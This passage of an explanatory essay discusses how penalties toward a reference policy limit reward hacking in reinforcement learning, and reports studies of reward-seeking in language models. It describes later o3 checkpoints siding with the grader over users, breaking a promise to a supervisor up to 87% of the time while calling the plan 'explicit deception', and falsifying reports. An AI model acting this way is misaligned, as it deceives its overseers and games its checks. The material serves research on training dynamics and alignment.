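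The penalty for continuing to act strangely may be even smaller, because a good predictor assigns more probability to strange behavior after a strange first step. A language model given two paragraphs of insults will predict a third, so the penalty falls mainly on the first departure. An agent that can bring about unfamiliar situations can therefore escape much of the penalty's influence.

Uncertainty about whether the person would take an action reduces the KL penalty on it, whereas the lava-avoiding robot treated uncertainty as a reason for caution. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do", so that this uncertainty counts against the action.

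Their result is mainly a warning about stronger agents. They considered the systems of 2024 too weak to show exactly the failure they describe, but they also fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the theory is plausibly relevant in practice. Their alternative remains theoretical, and in practice an agent that avoids everything a person might not do may avoid most useful actions in a new situation.

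### Penalizing changes in what the agent brings about

Most KL penalties compare the probabilities of actions, but a small change in actions can have large consequences. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions while working on a company's files. At one early step, the reference policy has a 1% chance of deleting the backups. The new policy always deletes them and otherwise behaves identically. The KL divergence at that step is log(100), or 4.6, which averages less than 0.005 per action. Yet the new policy spends almost all of its time without backups, a situation the reference policy seldom reaches.

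Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore penalize changes in the occupancy measure, which is how often an agent visits each state and takes each action there. They also replace the KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ² = sum over states and actions of (new frequency − reference frequency)² / reference frequency

In the example, if the deletion comes at the very start, χ² is about 99. χ² divides by the reference frequency, so it becomes large when something rare is made common.

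Their theory starts from a written reward that correlates with the true one in the situations the reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as what happens when optimizing the written reward gives a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this definition, gives the strength of the penalty as:

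λ = σ × √(1 − r²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the written reward, and r is its correlation with the true reward. λ is 0.14σ when r is 0.99 and 0.87σ when r is 0.5, so the worse the written reward, the closer the agent has to stay to familiar states. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that improving this penalized objective also improves the true reward. But the designer has to estimate r without knowing the true reward, and a correlation that holds in ordinary situations gives no direct information about unusual ones.

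They tested the method in several environments for studying reward hacking. Penalizing occupancy gave a higher true reward than penalizing actions in all of them. In some environments, they struggled to find a weight for the action penalty that prevented hacking and still allowed a worthwhile improvement. The χ² penalty was less sensitive to its weight than the KL penalty and often gave a higher true reward.

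Switching from actions to states is not enough on its own, because Kwa and colleagues' argument about heavy tails also applies to a KL penalty on states. The χ² divergence works better in the heavy-tailed example above, where it stays near 100 in all three rows of the table while the KL divergence shrinks almost to zero. With an even heavier tail, the χ² divergence would also fail.

Whether to penalize actions or states matters less for a chatbot that writes one reply. The state is only the text so far, so the penalties on successive tokens add up to a penalty on the whole reply. The choice matters more when a model runs programs, edits files or sends messages, since one ordinary-looking command can change everything that follows. An occupancy penalty can discourage a damaging result that the reference policy rarely causes, even if nobody listed that result. Like any prior, it can't help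 with damage that the reference policy causes regularly.

### Whom later versions of o3 tried to please

It is hard to tell from ordinary behavior whether the prior survives long reinforcement learning. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does what it expects to be rewarded for will act alike whenever both aims lead to the same action. A KL penalty doesn't distinguish them either, because it depends only on output probabilities.

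Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models side with users or with the grader, the automated process that scores their work. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents, using a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. If each copy used the grader's preferred style from its own documents more than the other copy did, the model was siding with the grader.

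The researchers chose style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, though it did less well with a model trained to please users.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run for capabilities that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. When the documents set those other parties against each other, the results changed much less over the run. The researchers tested other explanations, such as later versions being better at absorbing the documents, but none accounted for the change.

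Another experiment involved keeping promises, which people care about much more than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but keeping the promise meant failing the coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
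|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change in belief roughly doubled the odds that the early version would break the promise and multiplied them by almost 70 for the late version. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before reading any of the documents.

Human text contains ample evidence that people expect others to keep promises, and the late version still had this knowledge. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, it describes the plan to break the promise as "explicit deception" in its reasoning, then carries out the plan. It also wrote understandable English throughout. A model can therefore retain the fluent language and the knowledge of people's expectations that its prior supplied, even after the prior has stopped determining what the model does.

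Grammar may be more durable because breaking its rules seldom increases the reward. Promises are more like the rules about property and consent discussed earlier, and here breaking the promise made the difference between passing and failing the task.

The experiment is a limited test of priors. It compared versions from one run and did not vary the strength of a KL penalty, so it can't show whether a stronger penalty would have kept promise-breaking rare. The versions also lacked the safety training that developers normally add before releasing a model. Even the early version broke its promise fairly often, so human text alone had not made it reliable.

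Reinforcement learning did not have this effect when vigji, a LessWrong user, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026). Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The study was a small course project, and it isn't clear which of the many differences between the models mattered.

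What a model has learned to do for reward may be one factor in how far it shifts toward a grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of two open models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style question, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the corresponding shifts were 2 and 15 points. The training had apparently taught both models something more general than how to cheat on tests.

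### Why traits spread without a reward

Nobody rewarded R1-Zero for mixing languages, and o3's developers presumably did not set out to reward broken promises. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how such traits can spread, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. When each round of training makes replies more common in proportion to their reward, the equation takes a simple form:

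change in a trait's average level = covariance of the trait with reward / average reward

Suppose half of a model's replies have a confident tone, and 60% of these are correct, compared with 50% of the others. A correct reply earns a reward of 1. The covariance between confident tone and reward is 0.025 and the average reward is 0.55, so the share of confident replies rises by about 4.5 percentage points after one round. If the accuracies stay the same, the share reaches 86% after ten rounds, even though the reward has no term for tone.

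The paper first demonstrates this with a simple simulated policy that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended on an action's quality, and each action also had a trait that correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. The paper then tests the equation on small language models.

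Training for reward can help or harm an unstated expectation. R1-Zero also learned to recheck its work, with a sudden increase in the word "wait", although its reward had no term for checking. Checking probably spread because it led to correct answers. Readable language had no such advantage, and it may have had a slight disadvantage, since DeepSeek's language reward reduced performance. Whether an unstated expectation survives training depends on whether meeting it or breaking it goes along with earning reward. A KL penalty toward a fixed reference policy resists useful new habits as much as harmful ones.

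*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The paper tests the framework on several training setups.

*Physics of RL*, an online essay, uses a toy mathematical model to study when training favors reward-seeking, or reasoning aimed at whatever earns reward. Its hypothesis is that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. A plausible reason is that working out what the grader rewards can help on any task, while a trick for passing one set of tests helps only on those tests. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate if the training is diverse enough. Each tenfold cut in its starting probability multiplies the diversity needed by a roughly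 constant factor.

Training on varied terrain made Heess and colleagues' simulated walkers more robust, and training a language model on varied tasks should likewise discourage tricks that work on only a few of them. But if every task has a grader, this variety may also teach the model to pay attention to graders, because doing so could help on every task.

The starting model still matters. Geodesic, a research group, focuses on the properties a model has before heavy reinforcement learning begins. Its *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which behavior that is common at the start receives more reinforcement and so becomes more common. A developer could use this effect by making honest ways of completing tasks common before reinforcement learning, much as DeepSeek used its few thousand examples to make readable reasoning common.

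These are toy models, and neither shows how large the effects are in a commercial model. If the model in *Physics of RL* is roughly right, a better starting model raises the amount of varied training needed before reward-seeking takes over, but doesn't prevent it. The developer would also have to find the tasks where breaking an expectation earns more reward than keeping it, and change how those tasks are rewarded.
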